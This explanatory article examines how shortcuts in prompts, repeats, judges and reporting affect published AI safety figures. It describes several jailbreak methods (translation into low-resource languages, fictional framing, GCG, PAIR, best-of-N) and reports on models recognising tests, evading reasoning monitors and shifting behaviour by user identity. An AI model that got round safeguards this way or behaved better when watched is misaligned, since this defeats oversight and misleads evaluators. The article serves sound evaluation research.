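# The tradeoff between speed, cost and accuracy in AI safety evaluation, and its effect on published safety figures

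## What does a safety evaluation measure, and where can it be cut short?

A safety evaluation is a test that estimates how often, or how severely, an AI system does something harmful or unwanted under stated conditions. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes, university groups and third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims) run them too. The system tested is usually a language model, which produces text in reply to a prompt, or an agent, which uses a language model to work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The published result is usually a percentage, such as how often an attack works (12% of the time) or how often a model cheats (in 4% of runs). To produce that percentage, evaluators have to choose the prompts, decide how many times to try each one, and find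 a person or a program to judge the answers. They can do each of these steps carefully or cut it short to save time and money.

### Capabilities, tendencies and effects in the world

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a tendency that distorts a model's decisions can make it fail at a task it is able to do. For example, a model may habitually answer when it lacks the necessary information.

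Capabilities and propensities also require different evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of inability, since the tester may have prompted the model badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, and to use different test items for this than for the final score. A propensity, by contrast, is a rate, and it is meaningful only relative to the prompts, settings and pressures that produced it.

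Testing a model also differs from testing what happens when people use it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a chatbot that can state a technically sound laboratory protocol. This doesn't show whether the protocol was easy to find elsewhere, or whether a malicious person could use it. An uplift study addresses the second question by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Novices with access to models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the result is not very informative. Exploratory analyses suggested that the model users got further through the protocols. The trial gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that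 a model with high scores on written biology questions would help novices.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is an example of an intermediate design. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice biology tasks, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did coding tasks. Even an uplift study measures a proxy for harm, because evaluators don't carry out real biological attacks to test a chatbot.

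### Choosing prompts and running the model

The stages are easiest to see in a jailbreak test. A jailbreak rewords or disguises a harmful request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaks on three small models whose weights anyone can download. In one of the eight, software translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, the model replies, and the software translates the replies back into English.

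The draft guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides this kind of work into three stages: setting objectives and choosing a test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A slightly finer division into five stages is more useful for finding the shortcuts: choosing the prompts or tasks, running the model, judging the outputs, turning the verdicts into a number, and reporting the number.

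At the first stage, a careful evaluator writes down what the test should measure, then collects enough varied prompts to support a conclusion about it. A power analysis calculates how many prompts are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The usual shortcut is to use a small public list. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report that common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and they cite papers that cut these down to 40 or 50. Nguyen and colleagues used 50. The prompts are also similar to one another, mostly short, in English and limited to a single exchange. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that a small set can be enough when the effect is large, and that computing costs leave many academic groups little choice.

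A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same request can therefore be refused on one run and answered on the next. A careful evaluator uses the settings that real users get and runs every prompt several times. According to Beyer and colleagues, the dominant practice in research on attacks is instead to switch the randomness off and take the one answer that results.

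Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers, even with the randomness left on. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 once each, without a jailbreak, their language-model judge found no successes. When they repeated each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Whether the model is considered safe therefore depends heavily on whether users are expected to try again after a refusal.

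### Judges, from cheapest to dearest

A judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat any judge as a stand-in for an ideal success criterion that evaluators generally cannot apply directly. When the criterion is a company's policy, for instance, the ideal is an expert ruling on whether each response violates it. The careful option is to have trained people read the outputs, or at least to check an automated judge against such people on a representative sample. The shortcut is to skip that check and trust the automated judge because it worked in another paper.

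Keyword matching costs almost nothing. A program looks for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. It doesn't check whether the answer is relevant to the request. For the translation attack, keyword matching gave Nguyen and colleagues a success rate of 96.0%, while a language-model judge gave 2.7%. The outputs explain much of the gap. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

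The next step up is a trained classifier, a smaller model that learns from labelled examples and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that some researchers borrow classifiers meant for moderating toxic content. These are a poor fit because an answer can contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, and dangerous instructions can be polite. Other classifiers are made for the purpose. The one in HarmBench, a standard test collection, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Any classifier is less reliable on output unlike its training examples. For one jailbreak, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used found no successes on any of the three models, while their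 language-model judge put the success rate at 37.3%. That disagreement alone doesn't establish which was wrong.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions for grading. It takes in the request and the whole response, and the instructions can be a single question or a detailed scheme. StrongREJECT, a widely used scheme, first has the judge decide whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rate how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

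$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores zero. A response with $s = 4$ and $c = 3$ scores 0.625, which counts as a success because it exceeds the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used. The "convincing" rating depends on how the text reads, so a fluent recipe that would fail in the laboratory can score well. Language-model judges also have other biases, for example towards or against a certain tone.

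Paid annotators can notice when an answer is evasive, nonsensical or off the point in ways the instructions didn't anticipate. They also disagree with each other. In one dataset that Mu used, three annotators labelled each of 400 responses and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so some of an automated judge's "errors" are cases on which people differ. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) adds that results vary with the annotators' creativity and motivation, and that the work can expose them to harmful material. Ordinary annotators mostly cannot tell whether a technical answer is correct.

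An evaluator needs domain experts, such as virologists or security researchers, to assess whether the content a model produces would work and how much it would help. Experts are the most expensive option, and their assessments also have limits. In 2023 Anthropic described expert probing of models as more art than science, because no standard process existed. Some national-security topics also require people with security clearances, who may be unable to tell the developer what they found.

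### Checking a judge on 100 outputs

A human reference label is a verdict by trained people, used as the standard for checking an automated judge. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a model, gets one output for each, and has both the trained people and the automated judge rule on each output.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Reference label: harmful** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
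| **Reference label: harmless** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack is counted as having produced harmful output. The rate is 24% (24 out of 100) according to the automated judge and 20% according to the reference labels.

Recall, the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, is 80% (16 of 20). The false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmful, is 10% (8 of 80). Precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right, is about 67% (16 of 24). False positives raise the published attack success rate, and missed cases lower it.

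Overall agreement, which papers often quote, makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The judge agrees with the people on 88 of 100 outputs here, but a program that marked everything harmless would agree with them on 80. On one of Mu's datasets, a judge with 85.5% agreement had a precision of only 64.7%. A match between the two attack success rates is also weak evidence that the judge is accurate. If this judge had missed eight harmful outputs instead of four, it would have reported the same 20% rate as the people, with 16 wrong verdicts out of 100.

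### From verdicts to a published number

With one output per request, the fourth stage is a matter of counting. With several, the evaluator has to choose what to count. Much of the jailbreak literature counts a request as a success if any of up to $K$ answers passes the judge:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests with at least one successful answer}}{\text{all requests}}.$$

This rate is the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer, and it can differ enormously from the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose the 20 harmful outputs in the table came from 20 requests with five answers each. The rate is 20% if they all came from four requests, and 100% if every request produced one. More attempts per request also raise the rate, even if the attack does not change. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the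 chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time per attempt reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to produce a false positive.

A careful evaluator chooses a calculation that fits the purpose, such as an average for typical behaviour or a worst case for risk, and keeps the results for individual prompts. The shortcut is to report one average over everything. A model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time may always comply with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest, or it may comply with every request one time in ten. A developer would want to fix these two models in different ways. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a method for separating variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question.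 In its example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, but on the first task the answers to any one question were steadier and the differences between questions were larger.

The next step is to report the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to give a range of uncertainty, keep full logs of the model's and the judge's outputs, and record the model version and all settings. Evaluators can cut this step short by reporting only a percentage, and Beyer and colleagues find that safety papers rarely offer more. In their example, 75 successes on 150 prompts give a success rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a method that scores 45% or 55% may not actually differ.

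An interval also depends on which questions the score is meant to represent. NIST separates performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because another draw of questions would have given another score. Two models can differ clearly on the test questions even when the data don't show which is better in general. In safety, people usually care about the general claim, since attackers don't restrict themselves to a published list of 50 requests.

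### Two parts of accuracy, two parts of speed

"Accuracy" covers both reliability, how far a repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity, how far it captures what its users take it to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues identify reliability with sampling variation and validity with systematic mismeasurement, and they argue that comparisons of attack success rates suffer mainly from mismeasurement. Keyword matching, for example, is a perfectly reliable judge because it returns identical verdicts on the same outputs, but those verdicts can be invalid because it counts a translated request as a successful attack.

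More prompts and more attempts make a score more reliable, but they can't make it valid if the judge is checking for the wrong thing. A narrow confidence interval around an invalid score may do harm by making it look solid. Anthropic had a validity failure with a test for social bias, on which 0 means no bias. The staff were pleased when some of its models scored 0, but after a colleague who had helped develop the test suggested checking, they found that the models weren't answering the questions.

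Validity can also fail because test results may not carry over to use outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behaviour. If it does, even a perfect count of harmful outputs shows only how the model behaves under test.

"Speed" also needs to be split, into computing time and calendar time. Computing time is how long the machines take to generate and judge the outputs, and an evaluator with money can often shorten it by renting more machines. Calendar time is how long it takes to get from the decision to evaluate to a usable result, including the weeks when people write software, recruit annotators or wait for another organisation. Anthropic's bias test is multiple-choice, yet one engineer needed an uninterrupted week to implement and check it. Its developers had spent about two person-years building it, spread over eight people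 and six months. Renting more machines would not have shortened either task by much. Both kinds of time belong in the evaluation budget, along with money and staff. A language-model judge saves a great deal of calendar time because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for people to read the outputs.

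## Why would speed, cost and accuracy conflict?

At each stage of an evaluation, the careful option takes more work than the shortcut. It seems to follow that nobody can have a safety figure that is quick, cheap and accurate at once. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A more accurate figure takes more work: more prompts, more repeats, longer agent runs or better-qualified judges.
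2. Evaluators have to pay for that work, and they have to pay more to get it sooner.
3. They have a limited budget and a deadline.
4. They have no other method that would give the same accuracy for less.

Evaluators who keep to the budget and the deadline must therefore accept a less accurate figure, and a more accurate one will cost more or arrive later. This follows only if no better method exists, since evaluators who have been wasting effort can improve speed, cost and accuracy together.

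The argument has no clear author. Brain Drip's *The Evaluation Triangle*, an anonymous and undated web page about testing AI agents, states that thoroughness, cost and speed form a triangle in which improving any two compromises the third. The page presents this as a version of the project-management rule "fast, good, cheap: pick two", and the idea is probably most fairly described as that old rule of thumb applied to testing.

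The nearest published argument comes from a biomedical research paper, *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 14 benchmarks (standardised tests) for AI systems that assist biologists. The paper describes a "methodological trilemma" in which scalability, validity and safety are hard to maximise together. Tests of how well a model understands the literature scale well because a program can grade them, but models can score highly by exploiting quirks of the dataset. Tests of experimental design gain validity from expert graders, and in one case from researchers carrying out a generated protocol in a laboratory, but they scale badly. On one of these tests, even automated grading costs an estimated $10 to $50 per evaluation. Safety adds to the difficulty because there are far more possible combinations of experiments, reagents and conditions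 than anyone could test.

The trilemma that Weidener and colleagues describe is related to the speed-cost-accuracy tradeoff but differs from it. It combines speed and cost under "scalability", and it treats "safety" as a property that evaluators want to establish. Weidener and colleagues infer the trilemma from how people built the 14 benchmarks, and they didn't measure how much validity an evaluator loses for each gain in scale.

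*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) also describes a trilemma, the Alignment Trilemma, as part of a framework drawn from a survey of 373 studies. The framework concerns how benchmark scores and safety metrics can improve while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. Ulurmak and Kurban offer the trilemma as a checklist for engineers, not as a proof that its three goals are incompatible. Nobody has proved that speed, cost and accuracy must conflict either, and whether they do depends on prices, deadlines and methods.

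### What careful work costs

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes accurate human studies as time-consuming and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) finds the same view in papers that justify using automated judges. One of those papers calls high-quality human annotation "costly and not scalable".

In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and graders check the results against 8,316 criteria. If an expert needed five minutes for each criterion, grading one agent's attempt would take 693 hours, or about 17 working weeks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reports that a small language-model judge can do the grading for $1,320, or $66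 per paper. A stronger judge costs about $830 per paper, so evaluators have to choose between a cheaper judge and a better one even when no people do the grading.

Accuracy usually requires more work, but paying human annotators doesn't guarantee it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and quality criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all. An evaluator who hires more annotators without first defining what they should look for mostly gets more answers to an unclear question.

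Running the models has also become expensive, mainly because evaluators now test agents. A multiple-choice question takes one short answer, while an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which the evaluator has to pay for. Hugging Face gives these prices:

| Evaluation | What it includes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---:|
| HELM (2022) | one language model, 42 sets of mostly short tasks | $85–$10,926 |
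| GAIA | one agent, all tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | one agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | one agent, 20 papers to replicate | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks | $40,000 |

These benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, but safety tests of agents have the same cost structure. The agent has to work through the task before anyone can see whether it misbehaves. The agent prices cover only a single run. Eight runs of everything would bring the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to about $320,000, and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation of one agent to more than $75,000.

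Some test materials are expensive to buy. EquiStamp, a third-party evaluator, received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the models.

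Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings four days later. On November 6 it received updated versions of the model that were candidates for launch, and it sent its final report a week later, on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

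Still, the four-day findings were useful. One test checks whether a model will help someone get past the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Even a hurried test with an imprecise judge would have found a difference that large. A short deadline is a bigger problem when the evaluator is looking for a small difference or a rare failure.

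### Exchanging money for time

The argument assumes that getting work done sooner costs more. For rented computing this is often false. Suppose an evaluation has $N$ separate tasks that each take $h$ hours, and the evaluator rents $M$ machines at $c$ dollars an hour. If $M$ divides $N$ evenly, then

$$\text{calendar time} = \frac{N}{M}\,h, \qquad \text{cost} = N\,h\,c.$$

The number of machines affects the time but not the cost. MLE-Bench, in which an agent has 24 hours for each of 75 competitions, needs 1,800 machine-hours. At $1.50 an hour that comes to $2,700, whether the evaluator rents one machine for 75 days or 75 machines for one day. (The fees for using the model account for the rest of the $5,500.)

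When each attempt takes 24 hours and can't be split between machines, an evaluator can't get results in less than 24 hours. Testing how an agent behaves over a week of continuous work takes at least a week. The evaluators' own work also has a minimum time. They often need to read the first results before they can decide what to test next, and ten people can't do this ten times as fast as one.

Limited access can delay an evaluation even when its tasks could run in parallel. Outside testers often share one connection to the model, and the developer caps how many requests it will accept. Axios reports that testers quickly reach the cap and can't finish large evaluations in time. Buying more machines doesn't help, because the developer controls the cap. The developer usually controls the deadline too. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, attributes both problems to companies giving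 access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. The deadline is therefore partly a policy choice, and a developer or regulator could relax it without better methods. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training because he thinks a misaligned model could do harm before its release.

Qualified people are harder to get quickly than machines. An audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). An evaluator with a large budget can hire such people away from other employers, but this doesn't increase their number. If every evaluator tries it at once, the main effect will be higher salaries.

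Evaluators can also save money by waiting. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a $40,000 study of what AI with a certain level of skill can do might cost about $4,400 if it were run a year later, provided any model with that skill will do. By then, however, the skill will also be cheap for everyone else, including people who want to misuse it. Evaluating new capabilities early leaves time to prepare, but Cottier estimates that doing so thoroughly could cost millions of dollars a year.

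### An error that more runs don't remove

So far the argument mostly holds up, with exceptions. It has a different weakness in its picture of accuracy, which suggests that an evaluator with enough money and time could reach any accuracy at all. Suppose a model fails at one rate in tests and at another in ordinary use, and call the difference between them $b$. If $n$ is the number of independent runs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result, then the expected squared error of the measured rate, taken as an estimate of the rate in use, is

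$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real uses but only 6% of tests, because it sometimes recognises a test and behaves better. With 100 runs, the typical error (the square root of the expression above) is about 4.7 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, it is still 4.0. The evaluator has paid a hundred times as much for a slightly smaller error, and the 95% confidence interval, about 5.5% to 6.5%, now excludes the true rate of 10%.

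Models respond to cues that evaluators tend to treat as irrelevant. In *User awareness in frontier models*, a study from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) changed only who the user appeared to be. They wrote 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. With each profile in view, Anthropic's Claude models predicted their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimated their chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

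When the user seemed to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems, than with ordinary users. Its average refusal rate on borderline requests was the same. The differences were larger for particular individuals. When the user seemed to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was suspicious of the requests 7.3 points less often than with ordinary users. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

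Zhong and colleagues also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With Askell, 22 of the models reported lower confidence in their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them.

These average effects are small, and recognising a user isn't the same as recognising a test. Claude mentioned being in an evaluation in only 1.5% of the main trials, too few to explain the results. But the study matters for published figures because many alignment tests use invented names and companies. If a model treats some real people differently, repeating such a test won't reveal it.

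Reading a model's reasoning is one way to detect whether it changes its behaviour in response to the user's identity, but this method has become less useful. In a comparison across models, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning records. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in fewer than 3%, although they still changed their behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning it in 63%.

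Developers report similar problems with evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together these findings are a problem because those monitors are one of the main tools for noticing that a model has recognised a test. OpenAI had already warned, in an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for the previous model, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

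Some shortcuts may make tests easier for models to recognise. An evaluator can write the earlier messages in a conversation and present them as the model's own, instead of letting the model reach a difficult situation itself. Research published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that when Claude Opus 4.5 was prompted to look for such messages, it detected those that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning anything wrong. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the whole scenario, so spending more here might make the test more valid.

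The same is true of other mismatches between a test and real use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that many benchmarks reach the model through a programming interface, while most people use an app that may also search the web. Testing the app takes more effort, but evaluators know how to do it. They have no comparable remedy for evaluation awareness. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user identity, told Krywko. Chiodo suggests sampling how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, but Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems.

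A second limit is that more spending lets evaluators test more situations, but never all of them. A failed test is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement* that the number of situations to try multiplies with each new condition. Ten conditions that can each be on or off, such as web access or a stated deadline, give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs. Those runs would still miss any condition that nobody had thought to include.

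### The HELM counterexample

The best evidence against the tradeoff comes from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which a Stanford research centre released in 2022. Testing 30 models on 42 sets of tasks cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing. According to Hugging Face, *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (Perlitz et al., 2023) found that HELM could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. If the cost fell in proportion, the testing would have cost $500 to $1,000.

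Flash-HELM is a procedure based on this finding. It first gives every model a rough test that needs little computing, then uses more computing only on the models near the top, where the order is harder to settle. It is faster and cheaper than the original HELM and identifies the best model almost as well. The original was more precise than the ranking required, so the premise that no cheaper method would do as well was false in this case.

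Others soon got similar results. One group cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Another ranked 87 combinations of models and prompts using as few as 1 to 30 examples. These savings are possible because many questions do little to distinguish one model from another. If every model gets a question right, dropping it doesn't change their ranking.

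The savings shrank when evaluators began testing agents. The best method Hugging Face describes keeps only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the agents' ranking. Each task is a long run whose outcome depends partly on chance, so the result becomes unstable if an evaluator drops many tasks. There is no general way to reduce the work for benchmarks that require the evaluator to train a model as part of the test.

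Some improvements in agent testing are simple, though. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing, and it exposes a fault that thousands of extra runs would have left in place. Evaluators who skip such checks can still improve accuracy without giving up much time or money.

HELM is weaker evidence about safety figures, because a ranking is easier to preserve than a failure rate. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and another to 25%, and an evaluator tests each on 100 requests. The 20-point difference is about four times its standard error, so the evaluator will almost certainly rank them correctly. But if the safer model fails on exactly 5 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 2% to 11%.

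Errors that affect both models alike also tend to cancel in a ranking. A judge with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, like the one checked earlier on 100 outputs, would report 13.5% for the first model and 27.5% for the second. The order is right, while the first figure is nearly three times too high. (If one model's style of writing misleads the judge more than the other's, even the order can be wrong.)

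Shrinking a test reduces accuracy most when the failures it measures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests. A test with 10,000 requests would find about ten failures, but a test with 100 requests would find none about nine times in ten. The methods for choosing questions can make this worse. A filter that keeps tasks of middling difficulty works because models differ most on them, but the equivalent filter in a safety test would remove the requests that models almost always refuse, which is where the rare failures are. An error of 2% also matters little on a general-knowledge score of 70%, but it is larger than many of the failure rates that safety evaluators try to measure.

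How much a shortcut reduces accuracy depends on the decision the figure is used for. If a developer only needs to know which of two safeguards works better, a small test run on both may be enough. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires a roughly accurate failure rate, because the developer has to compare that rate with an acceptable level.

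## How much does the automated judge change the reported figure?

An automated judge changes the reported figure in a way that simple arithmetic can predict. Suppose that a share $\theta$ of a model's outputs really are harmful. A judge with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ flags a share $R$ of the harmful outputs and a share $F$ of the harmless ones, so

$$\text{reported rate} = R\,\theta + F\,(1-\theta).$$

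Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. A strict judge, with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, would give a measured rate of 9.5% + 4.5% = 14%. A lenient judge, with a recall of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.02, would give 3% + 1.8% = 4.8%. A developer could therefore seem to cut its failure rate by about two thirds just by switching from the strict judge to the lenient one.

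| True rate | Strict judge reports | Lenient judge reports |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 27.2% |

Statisticians have long used this relation for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and show that raw figures run too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. The crossover is at $F/(F + 1 - R)$, which is 50% for the strict judge and about 2.8% for the lenient one. (The formula also works backwards, from the reported rate to the true one, if people have labelled enough outputs to measure $R$ and $F$.)

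False alarms matter most for safe models, because nearly all of their outputs are harmless. If a developer cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the strict judge's figure falls only from 5.9% to 5.1%. An imperfect judge also shrinks the difference between two models, multiplying it by $R - F$. If one model fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the lenient judge's figures differ by 2.8 points.

### False alarms over many attempts

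When one flagged answer is enough for a request to count as a success, even a false positive rate of 1% can badly inflate the figure. Suppose a model gives 100 harmless answers to a request and the judge's errors are independent. The chance that the judge flags at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With 10,000 answers, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 also gives 63%.

The judge's errors are rarely independent. A judge may err mainly on one type of answer that only a few requests produce, so its false alarms cluster on those requests. It then wrongly counts less than 63% of requests, though still well above 1%.

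Missing a harmful answer matters less under this way of counting. If a request produces ten harmful answers, even the lenient judge has a 97% chance of catching at least one, again assuming independent errors. As the number of attempts grows, the published figure depends less on recall and more on the false positive rate, which favours attacks that rely on many attempts.

### Judges near chance

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, looked for this effect in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, using five attacks:

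- direct prompting, which sends the request unchanged, many times;
- GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request;
- GCG-REINFORCE, which lets a judge's verdicts guide that optimisation;
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request;
- best-of-N sampling, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

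People labelled 6,642 outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They used a five-level scale and counted anything from partial compliance upwards as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. They still found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of the judge's flags in this sample were false.

The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced set of 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most did little better than guessing. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped much. With one judge, JailJudge, the chance that a harmful Llama output scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on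 the attack.

To see how this affects published figures, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, best-of-N sampling went from the most successful attack to the least successful. Such a drop is expected for an attack that relies on repeated attempts, though this is only one case. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If only 20% of flagged outputs are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the model has produced something harmful rises from 20% with one flagged output to 89% with ten.

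The study's main limitation is that people labelled only outputs that one judge had already flagged. The harmless outputs are therefore all ones that judge had wrongly flagged, and the easy refusals are missing. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that every judge gets right. A judge that is right only half the time on the other 1,000 is still right 95% of the time overall. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes accuracy on flagged outputs, not on everything a model writes.

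The labels also can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, and the correction ignores them. Multiplying a reported rate by precision gives $R\,\theta$, the share of outputs that were harmful and that the judge caught. This is 9.5% for the strict judge above, close to the true 10%, but 3% for the lenient judge, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 4.8%. The fall of best-of-N sampling is good evidence that false alarms had inflated its lead, but weaker evidence that it is the worst of the five attacks, because the judge may miss more of the harm from some attacks than from others.

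The project also produced two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 harmful behaviours that judges handle most consistently, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain comes from selecting behaviours the judges already handled well, and the selection leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new judges, contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

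### One classifier, several error rates

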